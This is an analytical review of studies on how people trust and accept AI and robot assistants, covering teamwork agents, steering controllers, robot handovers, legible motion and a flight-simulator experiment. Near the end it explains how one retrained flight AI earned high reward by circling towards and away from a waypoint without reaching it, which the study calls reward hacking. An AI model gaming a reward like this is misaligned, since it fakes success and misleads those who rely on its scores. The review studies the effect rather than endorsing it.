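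IBTS did significantly better in two of the six combinations of kitchen and team size. In a two-player kitchen that required passing ingredients along a line, teams with IBTS scored 251.4 on average, compared with 217.0 for MEP and 173.7 for GAMMA. In a three-player kitchen where nobody could finish a meal alone, teams averaged 479.1 with IBTS, 435.1 with MEP and 423.0 with GAMMA.

Participants rated each AI on fluency, trust, satisfaction and how evenly the work was divided. Sheng and Paleja say that people generally viewed IBTS favourably compared with the other agents, but they report no statistical tests of these ratings. They conclude only that IBTS's higher scores did not substantially reduce how good a teammate people thought it was. Each rating covered all three kitchens together, so readers can't check whether people liked IBTS most where it helped most. In the three-player games,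 participants still trusted their human teammates more than any of the AIs.

Both studies compared several ways of training for performance, and neither included a partner trained on human recordings. Their results suggest that better training for teamwork can raise scores without reducing trust, but they can't show whether people would trust TALENTS or IBTS more than a weaker partner that plays like a person. In Mayer and colleagues' target game, after all, people favoured considerate agents even when a less considerate one gave the team a higher score.

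### When the best player also seems the most human

Hösch, Sestini and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Control in Multi-Agent Games*, did ask about human-likeness. Fifteen people played a shooting game in which two teams of two fight over a circle on the ground, and a team wins by holding it for eight seconds in total. They played against three kinds of AI team. In the first, a language model chose about twice a second which of four trained skills each agent should use, such as fighting or retreating to recover health. The second followed hand-written rules. The third used a single policy, trained by reinforcement learning, for everything.

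| Opponent | Games won against people | Participants who found it most human-like |
|---|---|---|
| Language model with trained skills | 25.6% | 9 of 15 |
| Hand-written rules | 13.3% | 1 of 15 |
| Single trained policy | 1.1% | 5 of 15 |

The team directed by the language model won most often against people. Participants also gave it the highest average ratings for skill, coordination, enjoyment and human-likeness, and it tied with the single policy on challenge. Nobody had trained its fighting skills to copy human players. If this result holds more widely, designers may often not have to choose between a capable agent and a human-like one.

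Several comments suggest that people judge how human an agent seems partly by its competence. One participant found the language model's team "too bad to be human", and another thought the single policy's team the most human-like because "They were better." Others responded to variety, and one said that opponents felt more human when they seemed to adapt to the player. An agent may therefore seem more human as it gets better, at least until it becomes better than people.

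Below first place, however, teams with better results did not always get better ratings. The single policy won only one of its 90 games against people, while the team using hand-written rules won twelve. Yet participants rated the rule-based team lowest on every scale, including skill. The single policy shot well but often stayed away from the circle, so it may have seemed skilled while losing. In games between the AI teams, its agents made about two kills per death, while the rule-based agents died about two and a half times per kill.

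The study was too small, and its task too unlike assistance, to show much about trust. Hösch and colleagues did not ask about trust, and the agents were opponents. Enjoying a fight against a clever opponent gives someone no reason to follow its advice. The team rated most human-like averaged only 2.8 out of 5, below the midpoint of the scale.

### Looking competent and being competent

The single policy's good ratings point to the main difficulty for the competence view, which is that people can respond only to the competence they see. Miyauchi, Groß and Chen (2026), in *Warmth and Competence in the Swarm*, measured actual and perceived competence separately. They simulated 125 teams of ten small robots. Each team had to find a hidden target area and get all ten robots into it as quickly as possible. The teams differed in the robots' speed, how far apart they stayed and how long each robot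 shared the target's location before heading there.

Ninety people each watched 15 of these teams online. They rated how warm each team seemed, meaning how friendly, approachable or cooperative, and how competent it seemed. They also rated how much they would prefer to have it as a team. The researchers then estimated how well these impressions and the team's actual speed in finishing the task predicted preference:

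preference = baseline + 0.74 × warmth + 0.92 × competence + 0.12 × performance

All three quantities on the right are in standard deviations, so a value of 1 means a fairly large step above average. Preference appears to be in points on the original seven-point scale. If two teams seem equally warm and finish equally fast, but one seems more competent by one standard deviation, the model predicts that people will prefer it by 0.92 points. If two teams seem equally warm and competent, but one finishes faster by one standard deviation, the predicted advantage is only 0.12 points.

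The total effect of performance could be much larger than 0.12, because that figure is what remains after the model has accounted for perceived competence. If finishing quickly makes a team look competent, and looking competent makes people prefer it, the model counts that benefit as an effect of perceived competence.

But other results suggest that impressions and performance were only loosely connected. The robots' speed affected how long the task took but had no detectable effect on how competent the teams seemed. Increasing the distance between robots from the smallest setting to the largest raised perceived competence by an estimated 0.6 points, perhaps because widely spread robots look as if they are searching thoroughly. Increasing how long robots shared the target's location, from the shortest setting to the longest, raised perceived warmth by about 0.7 points. Participants described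 this as helping the others, and one mentioned robots "not going to the target straight away". A designer could therefore improve such a team's ratings by making it look thorough and helpful, even if it finished no sooner.

The comparison also favours impressions because, as in Mayer and colleagues' game, each person gave all their ratings within moments and may have rated a favourite higher on everything. The clock measurement was not linked to the viewer's mood in this way. Miyauchi and colleagues cite earlier studies of single agents in which warmth and competence also predicted preference better than performance did, but those studies may share this problem if they collected ratings in the same way.

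Most importantly, the ninety participants only watched, and they lost nothing if the team was slow. In a second experiment, 16 people each controlled one robot alongside nine automatic ones and earned £0.50 for every round the team completed in time. But the researchers asked these participants about joint effort instead of preference, so the experiment can't show whether people care more about results when their own money depends on them.

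In the balancing experiment, most users of the original DDPG assistant thought it helped, but none reported high trust in it, so looking competent wasn't enough. They may have found it competent but cold. Or they may have been unsure how much it was helping, since a disoriented person can't easily tell which crashes the arrows prevented.

The researchers could test this second possibility by showing participants how often they crashed with and without each assistant, then asking about trust again. If trust ratings rose for the assistants that had prevented the most crashes, participants would merely have lacked evidence of competence. If the ratings stayed the same, better performance alone would be unlikely to earn those participants' trust.

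## Whether likeness or predictability makes movement acceptable

People can usually predict what a machine that moves like a human will do next, because they have watched other people move all their lives. If they accept its help, they may like the resemblance or just the predictability. If predictability is enough, a designer doesn't need recordings of human movement and can use any strategy that people can learn to anticipate.

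To tell these explanations apart, an experiment has to include movement that is predictable without being human-like, or the reverse. In the balancing task, an assistant that always pointed towards the balance point once the tilt passed a fixed angle would be easy to predict but not especially human-like. An assistant that replayed a person's habits would move like a human but could be hard to predict, because people are inconsistent. The air traffic controllers, for example, were inconsistent when they solved the same conflict several times. Mannan and colleagues tested neither kind of assistant, but some studies of steering wheels and robot arms come closer to separating likeness from predictability.

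### Fighting the steering wheel

A shared-control system for cars uses a motor to guide the car towards a *reference path*, its target line along the road. The turning force that the motor applies to the steering wheel is called *guidance torque*. A driver who wants to take a different line has to push against the guidance, and the torque she applies to do this is called *conflict torque*.

In a left-hand bend, many drivers move towards the inside of the lane so that the car follows a gentler arc. If the reference path is the centre of the lane, the motor then pushes the wheel to the right. The driver is still safely in her lane, but she has to hold the wheel against the motor until the bend ends or she gives in.

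Scholtens, Barendswaard and colleagues (2018), in *A New Haptic Shared Controller Reducing Steering Conflicts*, tested a system that was meant to prevent this. Its designers make four separate choices:

- The *human-compatible reference* is a path based on how people drive, which replaces the lane centre.
- The *strength of haptic feedback* sets how hard the motor pushes when the car leaves that path.
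- The *level of haptic support* sets how much the motor helps with the turn itself, even if the car is exactly on the path.
- The *level of haptic authority* sets how stiff the wheel becomes around the system's preferred angle, and so how hard it is to overrule.

The guidance torque comes from the feedback and the support:

guidance torque = F × (a × sideways error + b × heading error) + S × steering angle for the reference path

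Here F is the strength of feedback, S is the level of support, and a and b are fixed weights. If the car is on the path and pointing the right way, both errors are zero and the feedback disappears, but the last term still turns the wheel into the bend. Scholtens and colleagues compare feedback to a teacher who corrects every small deviation, and support to one who shows the way. They left the wheel at its normal stiffness, so the system had no extra authority.

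Sixteen people drove this system in a simulator at Delft University of Technology, at a fixed 24 metres per second (about 86 km/h). They had driven without help on an earlier day, and the researchers got the reference by fitting a driver model to their average path. They also drove with an older controller, which predicts the car's position 0.7 seconds ahead and pushes the wheel if that position is off the lane centre.

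With the new controller, the driver and motor pushed in opposite directions 2.3 times less often. In curves, drivers used 3.2 times less torque than with the older controller and 2.8 times less than when driving unaided. But they didn't rate the new controller as significantly more useful or satisfying than either.

The measure of conflict may explain part of this mismatch. It counts how often the two torques oppose each other, so a second of slight resistance from the driver adds as much as a second of hard resistance. Sixteen people is also a small sample for detecting a modest difference in ratings.

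### The path or the push

The new controller differed from the old one in both its path and how it applied force, so the comparison doesn't show which change reduced the conflicts. Scholtens and colleagues attribute much of the reduction to the change in force. The two controllers' feedback torques were about equally large, especially in right-hand curves, and only the new controller had a separate support term.

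A closer match to human driving didn't reduce conflicts either. The modelled path was typically within 0.04 metres of the drivers' average path in right-hand curves but 0.17 metres off in left-hand ones, yet drivers had fewer conflicts in the left-hand curves. The researchers suggest that the error happened to be towards the inside of the bend, where drivers wanted to go as they entered it, and that once the system had supported that first move, drivers accepted a path slightly different from their own. This is plausible, but the older controller, which followed the lane centre, also produced fewer conflicts in left-hand curves, so something else about those curves may have contributed.

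*Reducing conflicts in haptic shared control during curve negotiation* (Scholtens, 2018) appears to describe the same experiment with one more condition, in which the reference path came from each driver's own style. Drivers rated this version only marginally higher than the one based on the average driver. It was the only version they rated significantly above both the older controller and unaided driving, but two scores this close can fall on opposite sides of the significance threshold.

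A later Delft study, *Acceptance of Haptic Shared Control Design Choices for Car Steering* (Huijsing, Pool and colleagues, 2026), varied the force instead, testing several levels of support. Drivers' acceptance rose with the level up to a setting of 1. All the reference paths included moderate curve-cutting (Huijsing, 2022, *Effects and acceptance of haptic shared control design choices for car steering*). At the highest level, conflict was 70% lower than at the lowest, and steering effort was 81% lower than in unaided driving.

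Changing whose path the system followed had little effect on ratings, but changing how much it helped with the turn improved them and had a large effect on conflict. This suggests that the force matters more than an exact human likeness. The path still matters somewhat, because the remaining conflicts occurred where drivers entered and left the curves, and Huijsing expects that adapting the car's position before a curve to the individual driver would reduce them.

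All these versions with advance support followed a path that people might drive. None was compared with a controller that gives the same support along the lane centre. If drivers fought such a controller as much as they fought the older one, the human-like path would explain more of the benefit. If they didn't, a designer could get most of the benefit from any sensible path, as long as the wheel began to turn when drivers expected it to.

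Huijsing's result also counts against the view that people want a share in the work, since drivers did much less steering and liked the system better. They may have felt they still chose where the car went, and cared more about that than about the effort.

A model of the driver can also reduce conflicts without supplying a path to imitate. *MPC-Based Haptic Shared Steering System* describes a controller that predicts how a driver's senses, muscles and reflexes will respond to the wheel and sets its torque to suit. Nineteen people tried it in a simulator at Toyota Motor Europe. They reported fewer conflicts than with a commercial lane-keeping system, the measurements also showed fewer, and the car followed its path more closely. Drivers may not need to anticipate what a controller will do if it already predicts their responses.

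### Taking a cube from a robot

When someone reaches for a cup, her hand speeds up smoothly, moves fastest about halfway and slows down smoothly. The *minimum-jerk* model reproduces this pattern by keeping jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, as low as possible over the whole movement. For a straight reach of distance D that lasts T seconds, the speed is

speed = (D / T) × 30s²(1 − s)²

where s is the fraction of the time that has passed. The speed is zero at both ends and reaches 1.875 times the average halfway through. A hand that travels 60 cm in 1.2 seconds therefore peaks at about 0.94 metres per second.

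Huber, Rickert and colleagues, in *Human-Robot Interaction in Handing-Over Tasks*, had a robot arm hand wooden cubes to 12 people using either this minimum-jerk pattern or a conventional robotic one, in which each joint speeds up at a constant rate, holds its speed and then brakes at a constant rate. People responded faster to the minimum-jerk movement, averaging 0.39 seconds compared with 0.50 (p = 0.017, with four people excluded). They also felt safer with it, but they didn't rate it as more human-like.

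So people may benefit from a human pattern of movement without noticing the resemblance. But the two patterns differed in more than rhythm. With the conventional pattern, the hand followed a curve instead of a straight line and reached 1.46 metres per second instead of 0.97. The arm also shook, so the researchers delayed the release of each cube by about half a second to avoid dropping it. Most people would feel safer next to a slower, steadier arm, however human it seemed.

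Human-like movement can also affect people who only watch it. Watching someone move in one direction makes it harder to move steadily in another. *Biological Movement Increases Acceptance of Humanoid Robots as Human Partners* reports that a humanoid robot moving in a human-like, minimum-jerk pattern disturbed onlookers' movements, as a human did. An earlier study had found no such effect from a robot that moved at constant speed. This suggests that people process human-like movement differently, but it doesn't show that they accept the robot more.

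### Holding on to a robot that moves at the wrong speed

On a curved path, people slow down where the curve is tight and speed up where it is gentle. Edraki, Serré and colleagues (2026), in *Force-velocity coupling limits human adaptation in physical human–robot interaction*, write the relation as

v = K × r^β

where v is the speed of the hand, r is the radius of the curve at that point, K sets the overall pace and β is close to 1/3 in human movement. Akinade, Barros and Vernon (2025), in a paper on robot gestures, add that people's perception and anticipation of human movement follow this law too. It therefore links likeness to predictability.

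Edraki and colleagues had people hold a handle while a robot moved it around an ellipse 30 cm long and 10 cm wide. The robot's speed was proportional to the radius of the curve raised to the power β, and the radius is 27 times as large on the flat sides as at the tips. With β = 1/3, the robot moved three times as fast on the flat sides as at the tips, as a person would. With β = 0, its speed was constant, and with β = 2/3, it moved nine times as fast on the flat sides. Every lap took three seconds. People had to follow the robot without pushing or dragging, and it kept to its path however hard they pushed.

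Eighteen blindfolded people tried all three patterns, and they applied less unwanted force when the robot moved in the human way. They applied more force at points where the robot's rate of turning differed more from the human pattern. The forces were small, typically one or two newtons, about the weight of one or two small apples.

The researchers then had 41 other people practise for three days, each following just one of the patterns for 1,440 laps. The robot moved the same way on every lap, and the constant-speed pattern was about as regular as movement can be. Yet people who practised blindfolded didn't improve, while those who watched a cursor that turned red when they pushed too hard learned to follow the two unnatural patterns with less force.

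This is the best evidence here that likeness offers something that regularity alone doesn't. People had ample opportunity to learn what the robot would do, but their arms still couldn't follow it smoothly. *Velocity-Curvature Patterns Limit Human–Robot Physical Interaction* (Maurice, Huber and colleagues, 2018) reported similar results with an earlier version of the task. Practice and feedback reduced the force on unnatural patterns, but never below the level for the human pattern. In that version people could have improved by loosening their grip, so Edraki and colleagues added a buzzer that went off when someone's grip loosened.

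Prediction may still be the cause. Edraki and colleagues suggest that people may fail to predict the handle's speed at each instant, or to allow for the inertia of their own arms, which is different from not knowing the robot's habits. To examine inertia, they attached a 3 kg weight to the robot and compared the forces from the weight with the forces from two people. When the robot moved in the unnatural patterns, the people's forces resembled those of the weight, as if they were partly letting their arms drag on the handle. The resemblance was not clear with the human pattern.

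The researchers measured force, not preference, so these results don't show what people like. The results also matter mostly when the machine and the person are physically connected. Participants in the balancing task saw an arrow on a screen, which couldn't move their hands, so they could respond to an unnatural strategy at their own pace, within the limits of their reaction time.

Edraki and colleagues point out that human-like speed can also be the wrong choice. A robot that sands or paints a surface may leave it uneven if it slows down in curves, as people do. For such work, they recommend showing people the force they apply, at least while they learn, so they can adapt to the robot.

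### Matching expectations and showing intentions

"Predictable" can mean two things when applied to a robot's movement. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, call movement *predictable* if it matches what people expect when they know the goal, such as which cup a robot is reaching for, and *legible* if it lets them infer the goal quickly and confidently. Their experiments confirmed that the two properties can conflict.

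If two cups are side by side, the efficient way to reach for the right-hand one is almost straight ahead, which at first looks much like reaching for the left-hand one. A robot that swings its arm out to the right makes its goal obvious but takes a route people wouldn't expect.

Dragan, Bauman and colleagues (2015), in *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, describe this mathematically. They assume that people expect a robot to be efficient, so predictable movement minimises a cost based on the squared speed along the path. An onlooker who doesn't know the goal considers each candidate and asks how far out of its way the robot has gone if that is where it is heading:

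probability of a goal ∝ prior probability × exp(−detour)

The detour is the effort spent on the movement so far, plus the least effort needed to finish, minus the least effort needed to reach the goal from the start. If the detour is 0.2 for the right-hand cup and 1.0 for the left-hand one, and the two cups were equally likely at the start, the onlooker gives the right-hand cup a probability of 69%. Legible movement keeps the probability of the true goal as high as possible, especially early on, when the onlooker has seen the least movement.

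Dragan, Bauman and colleagues tested this with 18 people who prepared tea orders with a robot. The robot reached for one of four coloured cups, and the person had to work out which one and collect the matching ingredients. The robot's movements were predictable, legible or just *functional*. A functional movement reached the cup without hitting anything but could wander on the way.

When the cups were close together, people identified the right cup a third sooner with legible movement than with predictable movement, and 17 of the 18 participants were faster with legible movement. They were slowest with functional movement, but the researchers had deliberately chosen the least legible of several functional paths. Legible movement didn't reliably shorten the whole task, partly because some people looked back at the robot to check their guess.

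Twelve of the 18 preferred the legible robot. Trust ratings were much lower for functional movement than for the other two, but didn't differ significantly between predictable and legible movement. None of the three patterns came from recordings of people, so clearer movement alone can make a robot easier and more pleasant to work with. But Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, found that too much exaggeration makes a robot's movement confusing and people less confident about its goal.

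Participants also tended to rate the legible movement as more predictable than the one designed to be predictable. Some called it direct, although it took a longer route. To check this, the researchers asked 16 people online to imagine the movement they expected and then watch videos of both. These people had no task that depended on guessing the goal, and they chose the movement designed to be predictable about 70% of the time. The people who had worked with the robot apparently decided afterwards that they would have expected the movement that helped them.

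People may rate an assistant as predictable because they already like it, so the rating may not explain why they like it. The same goes for the other ratings they give alongside their preferences. A better method would be to stop the assistant partway, ask people what it will do next and count how often they are right.

### A robot that apologises

In *Believing in BERT*, Hamacher, Bianchi-Berthouze and colleagues (2016) found that most participants preferred a less efficient robot. The researchers told participants they were choosing a kitchen assistant from three candidates, all played by the same humanoid robot, BERT2. Each candidate handed over polystyrene eggs and some salt for an imaginary omelette. The researchers analysed results from 21 people aged 22 to 72. The table shows average ratings on a five-point scale.

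| Candidate | Behaviour | Chosen by | Satisfaction | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Silent, drops nothing | 6 | 2.23 | 2.57 |
| B | Silent, drops an egg and tries another way | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| C | Like B, but talks, looks sad and apologises | 15 | 2.76 | 2.66 |

The work took about 50% longer with C, mainly because it asked whether people were ready before each item and waited for a "yes". It often failed to recognize the answer, and one man had to repeat it until he had said it four times before he got an egg. Even so, participants felt less rushed with C than with A, and some thought C was quicker.

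The kitchen experiment tested whether people like an expressive robot, not whether they like one with a human strategy, so its result only superficially resembles the balancing result. All the candidates used pre-programmed movements, and the researchers varied speech and facial expression but didn't vary how human the movements were. Most people preferred C, but the trust ratings of A and C didn't differ significantly, whereas in the balancing experiment the difference was in trust.

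C's advantage may also have come partly from predictability. One participant said that its voice "stopped me wondering what was happening next". C also asked before each handover, so people could decide when they were ready. Comparing C with a candidate that announced each egg in a flat voice, with no sad face or apology, would show how much of C's popularity came from information and how much from its apparent feelings.

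The feelings clearly had some effect. When C asked at the end whether it had got the job, many participants became uncomfortable. One said "yes" but then chose A on the questionnaire, and another wrote "emotional blackmail". This is a reason to be careful with ratings of expressive machines, although participants gave their final choice on the questionnaire rather than telling the robot directly.

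People also lost little by choosing C, since the eggs were fake and the delay was about two minutes. Two people who chose C said they would pick A or B for a job at work, though one who chose A said the opposite.

### The driving style people think is theirs

A passenger in a self-driving car doesn't steer, so she can judge the car's driving style without having to coordinate with it. Engineers have often assumed that she would want the car to drive the way she does. In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018) tested this assumption with 15 students in a simulator.

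The students first drove a 9.6-mile course that included changing lanes behind a slow car and turning at junctions. In a later session they rode as passengers through some of the same situations. The car drove in four styles: the student's own, another student's, an aggressive one and a defensive one. The researchers changed the scenery and the order of the situations so that nobody would recognise their own driving. They also scored each style for defensiveness, using measurements such as the distance to the car in front, the speed in turns and how early the driver braked.

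The students tended to prefer a more defensive style than their own, but they also tended to believe that the style they preferred was theirs. They liked a style more when it seemed similar to their own, and this relationship was strong, even though their sense of similarity hardly tracked the actual similarity.

Basu and colleagues' measurements showed that how closely a car's driving matched a student's own had little to do with whether the student liked it. If they had only asked the students whether they liked cars that drove as they did, the answers would have supported matching the car to the driver. Perhaps the students overrated their own driving and wanted a car that drove as well as they thought they did. Or perhaps they liked a style first and then assumed it was theirs, much as the people who worked with Dragan's robot decided that its most helpful movement was the one they had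 expected.

A defensive car may also be easier to ride in. Passengers can't feel through the pedals when the car is about to brake, and a larger gap gives them more time to see that it will stop. Basu and colleagues didn't test whether this explains the preference. Their study also doesn't show whether passengers want a car to drive like a human, because people had demonstrated all four driving styles.

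Preferences also changed with the traffic situation, so a single setting between cautious and aggressive may not suit a passenger everywhere. Recordings of her own driving aren't enough to show which style she prefers as a passenger, because she may not be able to demonstrate how she wants to be driven. She may have to ride in several styles and say which she prefers in each situation.

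## Whether the finding holds in a flight simulator

To test whether the lessons of the balancing experiment apply to a harder and more realistic task, Mannan gave people two kinds of help in a flight simulator. One was an assistant that showed them how to fly. The other was an arrow that always pointed at the next target, which is easy to predict but doesn't move like a pilot.

In the balancing task, participants only had to push left or right, but in the simulator they used the joystick to roll the plane to either side and pitch its nose up or down. They saw the plane from behind and flew it through an arena to collect floating spheres (*waypoints*) in a set order. The next waypoint was green and the others were red. A flight ended when the participant had collected every waypoint or hit the ground, and then a new one began. PyFlyt's *Fixedwing Waypoints Environment*, the simulator's documentation,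 lists a default of four waypoints per flight, which is consistent with Mannan's results.

Mannan kept the plane's speed constant and removed the rudder control so that participants could concentrate on roll and pitch. The screen also showed the plane's height and an artificial horizon. Participants could easily lose track of the next waypoint or of which way was up, but they had more information to guide them than in the balancing task.

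### Four kinds of help and five predictions

The arrow depended only on the position of the next waypoint, so it showed participants where to go but not how to get there. The *ghost plane* was a second plane on the screen that showed the manoeuvres an AI would make, such as rolling left or raising the nose. Both ideas came from a project that guides health workers through ultrasound scans, where an arrow points to a vein and a "ghost probe" shows how to hold the scanner.

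The AI behind the original ghost plane was a performance-trained assistant. Mannan trained it with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, for 50 million steps in which it controlled its own speed and then for 20 million at the fixed speed. In a test, it completed seven of nine flights and crashed in the other two. It flew roughly, holding the stick close to full deflection about 75% of the time and flying upside down about 16% of the time.

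Twenty-six people completed both sessions, which were seven to ten days apart. In each session, they flew alone for five minutes, then for five minutes with each of two aids, in varying order. The first session compared the arrow with the original ghost plane. Mannan then retrained the AI on human flights from that session. In the second, they used the retrained ghost plane twice, once with it always on screen and once with it appearing only when they seemed to need help.

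Mannan made five predictions:

- **Performance:** AI help would improve people's flying, especially its safety.
- **Likeness:** Retraining on human flights would make the AI worse at the task but more like people.
- **Trust:** People would trust the retrained AI more than the original.
- **Type of help:** People would find the arrow easier to follow and trust it more, but the ghost plane would do more for safety.
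- **Timing:** People would crash less if help appeared only when they needed it.

### The arrow earned the most trust

After using each aid, participants rated their trust in the AI on the same seven-point scale as in the balancing experiment. They also rated the AI's effect on their performance, with 4 meaning no effect. For flying performance and frustration, the table compares each aid with flying alone in the same session.

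| Aid | Average trust | Average perceived effect | Waypoints collected | Crashes | Change in frustration (7-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrow | 5.50 | 5.69 | More (p < 0.01) | No significant change | −0.73 (p = 0.008) |
| Original ghost plane | 3.73 | 4.04 | No significant change | No significant change | −0.04 (p = 0.694) |
| Retrained ghost plane, always on | 3.38 | 4.00 | No significant change | No significant change | +0.46 (p = 0.215) |
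| Retrained ghost plane, only when needed | 4.00 | 4.65 | No significant change | No significant change | −0.35 (p = 0.206) |

In the discussion, Mannan reports trust scores of 5.69 for the arrow and 4.04 for the original ghost plane, but these are the scores for perceived effect. The mistake doesn't change the conclusion, because the difference in trust is just as large and significant (p < 0.001).

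The aid that people trusted most was also the only one that significantly increased the number of waypoints they collected. But in the balancing experiment, people gave lower trust ratings to the assistants that had prevented more crashes. Participants rated flying with the arrow as less mentally demanding than flying alone (4.42 against 5.04 on the seven-point scale), and flying with the original ghost plane as more physically demanding (3.92 against 3.23).

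Participants always flew alone first, so practice could explain some of the arrow's benefit. It doesn't explain why the arrow did better than the ghost plane, because participants had the same amount of practice before using either one.

The arrow's success fits the competence view, because people trusted the aid that helped them. It also fits the view that people want control, because the arrow left all the flying to them. Similarity to a human pilot is a harder explanation to support, since the arrow imitates no pilot, but matching could still have mattered because the arrow never contradicted a participant's own way of flying. The two aids differ in too many ways to show which explanation is right. Testing an arrow that showed which way to push the stick, as in the balancing task, would have separated the effect of a simple display from the effect of the kind of advice it gave.

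The safety prediction had mixed results. With the original ghost plane, people made gentler turns, as measured by the highest g-force in a flight, and reversed their pitch inputs less often. But they also flew upside down more and pushed the stick close to its limit more often. They may have been copying the AI, which often did both. Copying can't be the whole explanation, though, because people also pushed the stick harder with the arrow, which showed them no manoeuvres.

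All four aids kept people closer to a steady line towards the waypoint, which Mannan takes as a sign that they spent less time searching. None of the aids significantly changed *control entropy*, a measure of how irregular the stick movements are, although Mannan credits the ghost plane with improving it. Mannan compared ten measures for each of the four aids, and about two of the 40 comparisons would look significant by chance. Thirteen were significant, so at least some of the effects are probably real.

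### A distance between ways of flying

To measure how human the AI's flying was, Mannan used the *Wasserstein distance*, which shows how far apart two sets of measurements are. If each set were a pile of sand, the distance would be the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other. For a single measure and the same number of flights in each set, the distance is the average gap between the two sets' values, paired in order from lowest to highest.

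Suppose skilled people spend 10%, 20% and 30% of three flights upside down, and an AI spends 15%, 25% and 50%. The gaps are 5, 5 and 20 percentage points, so the distance, which is the average gap, is 10. A second AI that spends 20% of every flight upside down has gaps of 10, 0 and 10, and a distance of about 6.7. Its average share of time upside down is the same as the people's, but the distance isn't zero because its flights don't vary as theirs do.

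Mannan's score uses several flight measures to compare each AI with the participants who flew best alone. A lower score means the AI flies more like them. Mannan doesn't explain how the score combines these measures, which have very different scales. For example, the original AI reversed its roll input about 198 times per flight, while its control entropy was 0.52. If Mannan added up the raw numbers, the score would mostly reflect how often an AI reversed the stick.

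Mannan retrained seven versions of the AI with adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, the method behind SAC-AIRL in the balancing experiment. Each version learned from a different selection of human flights. The table lists the versions from most to least human-like and shows how each did in a five-minute test.

| Human flights used for retraining | Distance from skilled people | Flights completed | Crashes | Average reward |
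|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone and with ghost plane, successful only | 10.24 | 2 | 4 | 268 |
| None (the original AI) | 10.62 | 7 | 2 | 282 |
| Alone, successful only | 11.23 | 4 | 2 | 268 |
| With arrow, successful only | 11.48 | 5 | 4 | 278 |
| With arrow and ghost plane, successful only (used in the second session) | 11.56 | 7 | 1 | 274 |
| Alone and with arrow, successful only | 11.69 | 5 | 2 | 269 |
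| With ghost plane, successful only | 14.46 | 4 | 1 | 275 |
| With arrow and ghost plane, all flights | 18.79 | 0 | 1 | 310 |

Mannan considers the prediction about likeness confirmed because the most human-like version completed only two flights, while the original completed seven. But of the seven versions compared with the original, only that one was more human-like, and only by 0.38. The other six were less human-like than the original, even though they had learned from people and the original had not.

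The original version was the second most human-like and tied for the most completed flights, while the least human-like version completed none, so the table also doesn't show that being more human-like generally reduces performance. Mannan suggests that further training could restore the performance of the most human-like version without making it less human-like, but didn't try it.

The version that participants used in the second session learned from people who were following an arrow or a ghost plane, but the score compares it with people flying alone. Some of its training flights therefore reflected the original AI's manoeuvres as well as human habits. That can't be the only problem, because the version that learned only from unaided flights also scored as less human-like than the original.

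These scores are also based on very few flights. *Centered plug-in estimation of Wasserstein distances* (2022) points out that the usual estimate of the squared distance is too high on average. If the skilled people in the example flew three more times and spent 12%, 19% and 33% of those flights upside down, the distance between their old and new flights would be 2, even though their way of flying hadn't changed. The original AI's score comes from nine flights and the retrained AI's from eight, so the difference of 0.94 could easily be due to chance. *Exact Statistical Inference for the Wasserstein Distance by Selective Inference* (2021) describes a confidence interval that is valid even for small samples, but Mannan doesn't report any interval.

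### High reward without a single waypoint

The version that learned from all the flights with an aid, including crashes and flights that ran out of time, earned the highest average reward but never collected a waypoint. This was possible because of how the simulator rewards progress. At each step, an agent earns

reward = max(3 × progress towards the waypoint, 0) + 1 / distance to the waypoint

*PyFlyt* (Tai, Wong and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced the simulator, also describes a reward of 100 points for reaching a waypoint and a penalty of 100 for crashing.

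The agent earns points for flying towards the waypoint but loses none for flying away. If the formula counts progress in metres, a plane that gets 20 metres closer earns at least 60 points. It can then fly away and approach again for another 60, so two approaches earn more than reaching a waypoint. If the agent lost as many points for flying away as it earned for approaching, it would gain no progress points overall by going back and forth.

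This AI never reversed its stick or pushed it close to the limit. That would fit a plane flying in a wide, steady circle, alternately towards and away from the waypoint.

Mannan calls this reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way the designer didn't intend. But the retraining method rewards an agent for passing as human and doesn't use the simulator's points. The AI may have learned to wander by copying participants who couldn't find the next waypoint, and the simulator's formula gave it a high score.

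Mannan had planned to choose the retrained AI by its average reward, as in the balancing experiment, and would then have picked this version. Participants instead used a version that completed as many flights as the original AI.

Mannan describes the lack of control over the reward as a limitation of the simulator. But Tai and colleagues also provide a version of the reward that counts only waypoints and crashes, so an agent can't earn points by flying back and forth. Such rare rewards make training harder, but Mannan could have used this version to compare agents that were already trained.

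### Did trust fall because likeness fell?

Average trust in the ghost plane fell from 3.73 to 3.38 after retraining, so the prediction about trust was wrong. Mannan found that the retrained AI was also less human-like than the original, scoring 11.56 against 10.62 on a measure where higher means less human-like. Mannan suggests that people trusted the AI less because it flew less like a person. In the dissertation's conclusion, Mannan goes further and presents the flight study as evidence that people place more trust in assistants that behave more like them.

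The direction of both changes fits this explanation, but the evidence is weak. The fall in trust is not statistically significant (p = 0.195), and the difference in likeness has no error bars. Mannan also proposed the explanation after seeing the results. If trust had risen, the same likeness scores would have counted against the explanation.

Participants may not have been able to see a difference in how humanlike the two AIs were. Both AIs kept the stick close to its limit about 75% of the time and flew upside down about 15% or 16% of the time. They reversed the stick about equally often. The retrained AI turned a little more gently and strayed more from a direct line to the waypoint, which might have made it look less competent as well as less human.

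The two trust ratings also came from different sessions, at least a week apart, and everyone used the original ghost plane first. By the second session, participants rated their unaided flying much higher (3.23, up from 2.19; p = 0.002), and an overall score based on the flight data had also improved, though not quite significantly (p = 0.067). People who fly better may have less patience with an AI that tells them how to do it. Participants had also used the arrow in the first session, and some may have judged the ghost plane more harshly in the second because they missed the arrow. A group that used the original ghost plane in both sessions would have shown how much trust changes without retraining.

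The second session provides the clearest evidence against the explanation. Participants used the same retrained AI in two ways and trusted it more when it appeared only as needed (4.00 against 3.38, p = 0.005). Its policy was the same both times, so likeness can't explain the difference, which is also larger than the one Mannan attributes to likeness.

The study didn't properly test the prediction, because nobody used an assistant more human-like than the original. So neither the failed prediction nor the fall in trust shows whether human likeness matters.

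### Help only when needed

In the *just-in-time* version, the ghost plane appeared when a network estimated at least a 30% chance of a crash within the next half second, or when the next waypoint had been out of the participant's view for more than 30 seconds. Mannan set the crash-risk threshold much lower than in the balancing experiment because a higher one would have missed more crashes.

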